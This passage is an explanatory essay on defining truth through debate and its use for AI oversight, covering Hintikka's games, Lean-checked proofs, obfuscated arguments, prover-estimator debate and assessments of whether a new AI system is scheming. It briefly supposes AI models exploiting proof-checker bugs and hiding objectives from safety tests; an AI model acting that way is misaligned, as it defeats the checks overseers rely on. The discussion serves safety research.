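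Wright develops this objection from an argument that Alvin Plantinga published in 1982. Plantinga argued that if truth is what people would believe under ideal conditions, it follows that conditions are already ideal. The general mistake, known as the conditional fallacy, is to define how things are by how they would appear in a test, when carrying out the test could change how things are. The same problem affects more ordinary sentences, such as "This judge has never heard of Concorde", which may be true now but would become false if it were debated in front of the judge.

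Wright's repair is to put the condition in front of the whole definition. In terms of debate, it becomes:

If an ideal debate about P took place, then P would be true if and only if the judge endorsed it.

This repair works for N. If the debate took place, N would be false and the judge would reject it, as the principle requires. N can still be true without conflict if no debate takes place. The repair also works for Fitch's example, "the coin landed heads, and nobody ever believes it". Anyone who examined that claim under good conditions would either find that the coin landed tails or come to believe that it landed heads. Either way, the claim would be false and they wouldn't believe it.

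But the repaired principle is no longer a definition, because it covers what would be true if there were a debate and doesn't explain what makes an answer correct when there isn't one. For questions that a debate can't affect, we can still reason back to the actual answer. The number of primes up to 16 is the same whether or not anyone argues about it, so a judge for whom the principle holds would endorse the true count. The principle fails for a judge who thinks 15 is prime. It also fails for a judge who can't see the coin, since the debate doesn't affect how the coin landed.

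### Keeping part of the definition

A defender could limit the definition to certain subjects. Wright argues that truth can consist in different things in different subjects. For example, truth in arithmetic might depend on what follows from basic principles, and moral truth on what people with our moral sentiments would accept once they fully appreciated the other facts. According to MDWiki's *Crispin Wright*, he thinks superassertibility can serve as truth in some subjects, probably including morality.

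This limit is reasonable. The melted coin had a face that nobody saw, but it isn't clear that a moral question has a similar hidden fact. If no argument could ever show that the younger patient should get the ventilator, it is hard to see what would make it true that she should. The definition reading could then apply to the choice between the patients but not to coins, primes or airliners.

But the subjects would be hard to keep apart. Suppose the hospital lost a blood sample that would have shown that the younger patient couldn't survive even with the ventilator. The moral question would then depend on a fact that, like the melted coin, nobody could recover. Even after the best possible debate, the judge might endorse giving her the ventilator, and it would be wasted.

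The later Habermas avoids the problem differently, by treating a successful argument as establishing justification rather than truth. A judge who thinks heads and tails are equally likely is completely justified, even though the coin did land one way or the other. A hospital can likewise be justified in relying on a verdict that turns out to be wrong. This view preserves the practical value of debate, but anyone who relies on verdicts then has to ask how often they are false.

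### Hintikka's game

It is possible to define truth by a game with two opponents, as long as no judge decides who wins. The Finnish philosopher and logician Jaakko Hintikka developed such a definition from the 1960s onwards, and it became known as game-theoretical semantics. One player, the verifier, tries to show that a sentence is true, and the falsifier tries to show that it is false. They follow these rules:

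- For "A or B", the verifier chooses one of the two, and the game continues with that sentence.
- For "A and B", the falsifier chooses.
- For "there is an x such that …", the verifier picks an object to be x.
- For "for every x, …", the falsifier picks the object.
- For "not A", the players swap roles and continue with A.
- When they reach a simple sentence such as "this coin shows heads", the verifier wins if it is true and the falsifier wins if it is false.

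A sentence is true if the verifier has a winning strategy, which is a way to win whatever the falsifier does. Suppose there are three cups with two coins under each, and the sentence is "under every cup there is a coin that shows heads". The falsifier picks a cup, and the verifier picks one of the coins under it. If R(x, y) means that coin y under cup x shows heads, the verifier has a winning strategy exactly when

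∀x ∃y R(x, y)

In a debate about the same sentence, with the same moves, the side arguing for it has a winning strategy exactly when

∀x ∃y H(x, y) = 1

where H(x, y) = 1 means that the judge accepts that coin y under cup x shows heads. The formulas match except for the last step.

Hintikka's definition gives an answer even if nobody ever lifts the cups. A winning strategy is a list of which coin to choose under each cup, and such a list exists if each cup has at least one coin showing heads under it, even if nobody knows which coins those are. For the sentence "the coin landed heads", there are no moves to make, and the verifier wins if the coin landed heads. In the debate, however, a judge who assumes that unseen coins always show heads would accept the sentence about the cups even if all six coins showed tails.

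Some debates closely resemble Hintikka's game. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as debate with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. A novice can count the final score, and persuasion can't change it. The halving game for primes would be similar if a reliable computer test replaced the judge at the end. An opponent could then defeat the false total of seven every time. A debate about a coin would also work if the last move were to lift the cup and the judge could tell heads from tails. The contract debate has no such move, because even a debate about a single passage ends with somebody deciding what it means.

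## A proof in concepts the judge does not know

A debate about a mathematical proof, like one about a hidden coin, can end with a check whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive the debaters are. If each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, a judge who knows the rules can check a step without knowing what the proof is about.

Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know most of the words in any of these, so the debaters narrow the dispute until they reach one inference:

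1. The free functor, which leads from sets to groups, is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. Every forgetful functor is unique.
3. Every left adjoint is unique.
4. The free functor is unique.

Alice accepts 1 to 3 and rejects 4. The terms come from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but the judge can replace them with anything. Suppose the winner of a contest is the mayor's eldest child. If there is only one mayor, and nobody has more than one eldest child, there is only one winner. So the judge rules for Bob. Alice can't dispute another statement instead, because by naming Lemma 23.8 as the *first* mistake she accepted everything before it.

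Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. They also worry about a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements of a 100-statement debate. In theory such a judge is good enough, just as a novice can check a game of Go move by move. But the debate contains 98 overlapping groups of three statements, and if the judge has an independent 99 percent chance of assessing each group correctly, the chance of getting them all right is only about 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. They also cite experiments from 2020 in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People's rulings varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

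### What has the judge endorsed?

Even a judge who makes no slip may misunderstand the result. In everyday English, "unique" means exactly one. In category theory it usually means that any two candidates are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. Mathematicians can construct free groups in several ways, so strictly speaking there are several free functors. Statement 4 is therefore false if "unique" is read in the everyday sense, as the judge reads it, although it is true in the sense mathematicians intend.

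In the mathematicians' sense, the inference also requires that isomorphic functors have isomorphic left adjoints. A similar inference could fail for mayors, because if all mayors merely looked alike, their eldest children might not look alike. The requirement does hold for functors, but the judge had no way to know that the argument relied on it.

The judge has therefore endorsed the claim that statement 4 follows from the others on one reading of the words, not the intended theorem. This judge would rule the same way if we replaced every technical term with a made-up word. An ideal opponent could point out the ambiguity, but probably only by using more words the judge doesn't know.

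### Seventeen million lines

A computer can check steps far more reliably than a person can. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that people generally use software to check them. Lean is a language for writing these proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems.

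On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function. It gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to some limit can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

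People who had not followed the argument could establish within a day that it was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- The formal statement is the one already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
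- Several independent checkers accepted every step.

The last point matters because Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check proofs, and a bug there could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had just created a checker with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof, and this checker accepted the proof discussed here.

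Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a complete explanation of why. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft, dated November 22, has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

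### Reading the statement

Somebody still had to make sure that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. In words, Mathlib's version is:

For every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on), if ζ(s) = 0, then s has real part 1/2.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that they left the condition s ≠ 1 out of their first version. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean have a value everywhere, and Lean treats 1/0 as 0, so its zeta function gets an arbitrary value there. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. *The Twenty Lines*, Artificial Wasteland's clause-by-clause account of the statement, gives the value as about −0.977, so the omission did not make the statement false.

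Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example where a similar slip does matter. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a careless formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false and can't be proved. The opposite slip can make a statement too easy to prove, and even a flawless proof of it would establish much less than people think.

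Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that an AI had proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 papers. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did.

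If Lean's kernel is the judge, its verdict comes very close to defining what it means for a formal statement to have a proof. It doesn't define what it means for the Riemann hypothesis to be true, because the kernel would also accept a proof of the wrong formal statement. Similarly, the judge in the debate about Lemma 23.8 can reject a bad inference but can't tell whether the theorem proved is the one somebody asked about.

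### An argument that a system is safe

Most important questions have no formal statement to read. For example, an AI company might ask its current system to assess whether the next one is safe to use. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses such assessments, which estimate the probability that the new system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

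Researchers can't test the system by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and readings of its internal activity, and judge how much that evidence reveals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are reliably bad at some of these judgments and that AI-written research will make the mistakes harder to find. An AI might make a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as tipping off the system under test by naming a file scheming_test.py. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Later experiments usually expose a mistake in physics, but a company might deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone found the error in the safety research.

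Suppose Alice argues that the assessment holds up and Bob argues that it doesn't. The verdict can fail the company because the argument is too big for Bob to search, because the judge can't weigh the evidence as a whole, or because the argument uses concepts the judge doesn't have.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

A simple test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. Better versions of this test work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody has published a fast way to factor a number of that size if it is the product of two large random primes.

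*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to explain obfuscated arguments. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob has run the test and knows that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which range to dispute. In the halving game for counting primes, he always knew which half was wrong. Whichever range he picks here, Alice divides it again, and the judge ends up checking a candidate that almost certainly isn't a factor, so Bob loses even though he is right.

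An ideal Bob would know the factors, so the verdict after ideal debate is that the number isn't prime. The definition returns the correct answer, but nobody can train a debater that would lead a judge to it.

In this example, Bob could abandon Alice's ranges and show the judge the remainder instead. With a safety assessment, he might have no evidence that decisive. He might have good reason to doubt a conclusion that rests on 10,000 linked claims but be unable to identify the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem appeared in Barnes's earlier experiments, though nobody had tried to produce it.

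### Prover-estimator debate

Their remedy is to change Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw. He states how likely he thinks each claim is, and Alice has to show that he is wrong in a particular direction. The protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers yes or no to the main question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
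2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Another random draw makes each subclaim true or false with Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule works out whether the main claim would then hold. This counts as 1 if it would and 0 if it wouldn't. Alice earns the amount by which the result differs from Bob's earlier probability if she predicted the direction, and loses that amount if she predicted the opposite.
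5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. When a subclaim is small enough, a person judges it, and that ruling replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The rewards grow from round to round, so if Alice catches Bob late, she makes up for anything she lost earlier.

This also helps against an obfuscated argument. Suppose a number has 1,000 candidate factors, exactly one is real, and neither debater can tell which. Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0, and Alice misses the first reward. She then divides the candidates into ten ranges and claims that each is free of factors. Bob replies that exactly one of these claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a probability of 0.9.

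This fits his original 0 exactly, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. If she picks a range and divides it into ten again, Bob gives each part 0.99, and in the next round he gives each single candidate 0.999. A person then checks one candidate. If Alice has said that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. If she had said at the start that the number wasn't prime, she would have earned the first reward every time.

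Bob's calculation was easy here. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some Bob can use limited extra computation to find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. Their bound on this computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion, so Alice has to break claims into only a few parts at a time.

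### When doubt is a bluff

Bob can misuse this power. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that all 100 steps of an argument are correct. Bob lies by giving the claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them. He gives each step a 0.99 probability of being correct, so he is off by only 0.01 on whichever step Alice checks, and that may be less than the first reward he made her lose.

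His doubts here look just like his honest doubts about the prime number. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both. An honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on every part being right. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most

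ρ × ε

however the errors occur together. For the claim that all 100 steps are correct, ρ is 100. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of only 4, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues show.

If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way to break up almost every question, she will answer almost all questions correctly once training reaches equilibrium. But the incentive to do so may be weak. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of subclaims, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of only 1/4⁴, or 1/256, and training needs many debates to detect a difference that small. Stability is necessary only for a true argument to win, and a dishonest Alice gains little from an unstable argument.

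Proofs are usually unstable, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could demand Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use probabilities for claims that rest on evidence. This might be sensible, because their own main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint, which defined stability slightly differently. Three researchers, who then joined as authors, found and fixed the error, but a safety assessment that relied on the preprint would have repeated it.

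The protocol also fits poorly with the idea that the judge's verdict defines the correct answer. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the judge almost always agrees with Alice's last claim, because the candidate in front of them isn't a factor, even though Alice is wrong about the number. The correct answer is what Alice learns to say over many debates, and the judge doesn't endorse it in any single ruling.

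### Ten papers with one assumption

Suppose instead that the assessment is short enough for Bob to read in full. It cites ten papers, each with evidence that the new system isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues use such a case to show that a conclusion can be badly wrong even if every paper is right. The numbers here are added for illustration.

The company starts out thinking that the system is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a test that every safe system passes and that a scheming system passes with probability 0.55. The new system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming drops to

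0.55¹⁰ / (1 + 0.55¹⁰) ≈ 0.25 percent

But perhaps all ten tests rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes everything. If the theory is right, a scheming system passes each test half the time. The probability of passing any one test is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so no paper has to change a word. The probability of passing all ten is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the probability that the system is scheming is

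0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9 percent

The papers contain no mistakes, so Bob has to persuade the judge that Alice combined their figures wrongly. For that, the judge has to understand why a 10 percent doubt about one theory outweighs ten successful tests. Irving and colleagues suggest asking debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if someone has overstated it. That doesn't help here, since each paper's figure is accurate.

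Irving and colleagues anticipate this difficulty. Some arguments only work for a judge who understands how probability works, and a debater who wants to use them must first convince the judge that they are sound. More advanced arguments might depend on methods of reasoning that no person knows yet, and convincing the judge might be impossible.

Shared assumptions can also be hard to spot. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each one landed and whether they matched. Any two of these three facts are independent, but all three together are not, because any two determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research papers can be linked in the same way, so checking them in pairs wouldn't be enough. The judge could ask an AI to pick out the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust its choice.

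A judge who has never thought about correlated evidence will still reach a verdict, perhaps that the risk is 0.25 percent. If that verdict defined the correct answer, the correct risk would be 36 times lower because the judge didn't know enough statistics, not because of anything in the ten papers.

### Knowledge without a translation

Christiano's post *Inaccessible information* (2020) describes things an AI may know but people can't train it to report, because they can't check the reports. For example, an AI can learn to predict what somebody will say, since people can compare its prediction with what the person says. It may also have formed an accurate idea of what the person is really thinking, but nobody can directly reward it for reporting that rather than something that merely sounds right.

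*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explores the problem through an example in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera so that the picture looks the same. The AI might know this, so people train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Training therefore can't select for the honest reporter, even though the two would give different answers when the camera shows a fake.

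In a debate about the vault, Bob might say that the diamond is gone and point to a reflection at the edge of the screen. If the fake is perfect, he has nothing to point to and is in the same position as with the melted coin. But the judge at least knows what it means for a diamond to be in a vault.

The report's deeper problem, often called the ontology problem, is that the AI's picture of the world may use completely different categories from diamonds and vaults. A judge from 1750 who was asked whether a stone is radioactive would face a similar gap. The judge could learn that the stone makes a certain instrument click, and could rule on that, but wouldn't have the concepts to see how being radioactive differs from making the instrument click.

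A safety assessment could have this problem too. Suppose Alice argues that every scheming system has some property K and that the new system doesn't. K is a pattern she has learned from vast amounts of data, with no counterpart in human thought. The judge can see that the conclusion follows, just as with the free functors. Bowkis and colleagues expect that arguments about very capable systems may depend on concepts of this kind. A chain of definitions that a computer can follow connects "free functor" to things people understand, but there is no such chain for K. Irving and colleagues make the more general point that a judge can verify that somebody has applied a concept by fixed rules, but people constantly reason with concepts that nobody can formalize.

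Alice could offer a translation, for example that K means roughly "intends to deceive". Several translations may give the same answer for every system people have examined but different answers for the new one. The formula from the beginning of this report still returns a yes or a no, since it requires only a ruling. But a judge who said yes would be endorsing a sentence without holding a belief about K, and that sentence would make different claims under different translations.

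### Admitting ignorance

In all these cases, the best answer may be that nobody can tell, at least within the time available. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits this, but only if the debater can justify it. Otherwise debaters could avoid every hard question by saying they don't know. On the vacation question, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

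They illustrate the idea with a small game. Alice wants a high score and Bob wants a low one. Alice moves first, then Bob, and in some positions Alice gets a third move. The question is whether the score will be at most 4 if both play perfectly, and the debate may include only two moves. Two versions of the game give different results:

| | What Bob can do after Alice's first move | Score with perfect play | What a debate of two moves can establish |
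|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | End the game at 4 or at 2, depending on her move | At most 4 | The score is at most 4 |
| Game B | After her best move, end the game at 10 or let her move again | 5 | Two moves aren't enough to tell |

Game A also has lines of play that last three moves, but Bob can always avoid them, so Alice would lose if she claimed ignorance. In game B, Bob won't choose 10, because that is worse for him than the 5 Alice would get from a third move. He lets her move again, the debate runs out of moves, and she has shown that two moves can't settle the question. The answer is no, since the score is 5, but a debater who admitted ignorance would deserve to win.

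The same approach works on a larger scale. If Alice says that a game is too long to resolve in 100 moves, she and Bob can play it, with Bob trying to finish quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob proves her wrong if he wins within 100 moves. Alice can't prove her claim just by pointing out that long games exist. Professional games of Go, for example, very rarely go beyond 400 moves, though mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷.

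This gives the definition a third result besides yes and no. A judge could endorse "this debate can't settle whether the system is scheming", and the company would know not to rely on the assessment.

But the judge also has to recognize when ignorance is justified. In game B this is easy, because everyone can see that the moves have run out. With the ten papers, Bob might say that nobody knows how far the tests depend on one theory, and Alice might reply that he hasn't found a single error. A judge who doesn't understand correlated evidence could easily take Bob for a bad loser, and debaters trained with such judges would learn to sound certain.

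Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the two failures is easy to detect. If debaters plead ignorance too often, people will notice that debate has become useless. But if a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent couldn't win by pointing this out, there may be no sign of the failure, because the transcript would look like any other debate with a confident winner.

### Teaching the judge

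The obvious reply is to teach the judge the concepts before the debate. Irving and colleagues list this as a possible remedy for biased judges, and add that people may also improve with practice. A year of studying category theory would let the judge read Lemma 23.8, and an afternoon on probability might be enough for the ten papers.

But the person who finishes the course is a different judge. Before the course, the judge accepted that the free functor is "unique" and took this to mean that there is only one. Afterwards, the judge still accepts the sentence but understands "unique" as mathematicians do. In the case of the ten papers, the judge's ruling changes too. Each version of the judge has its own H, and so its own verdict after ideal debate. As with the search for superjudges, calling the later version better makes sense only on the evidence reading.

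A defender of the definition could reply that the course is part of the debate. Nothing in the formula prevents Alice from giving lessons in her statements, and Bob could challenge any he thought misleading. Then there is only one judge, who learns along the way. This is a fair reply, but it makes the permitted length of the debate very important, because a judge who has still never heard of a functor after ten statements might be a competent mathematician after ten thousand.

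It doesn't matter much who teaches mathematics, because students can check what they learn against examples and proofs. Property K is a harder case, because the only teacher who understands it may be the AI that wrote the assessment. If Alice's lessons lead the judge to see K as a sign of bad intentions and Bob's lead the judge to see it as a harmless habit, each set of lessons could make the other look confused, and the choice between them would decide the debate.

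Researchers could test a course on K by checking whether people who took it predict the behavior of unfamiliar systems better than people who didn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which non-experts get help with tasks that experts can already judge. A good result would show that K is a real pattern and that people can learn it. But researchers can make these comparisons only where a wrong prediction does no serious harm, and the company wants to know what the system will do when it could cause harm.

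Some knowledge may also be impossible to teach the judge in time. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers having AI systems help people understand whatever the AI has learned, but objects that training may discover things much more efficiently than human science can, even with that help.

Irving and colleagues mention a more cautious option of not using answers that nobody can explain. They think such answers may be less trustworthy and therefore dangerous to use, and that little would be lost by waiting for systems that can explain themselves, as long as the delay is acceptable. Under this option, if the only good argument for the new system depends on K, the company would keep using the old one.
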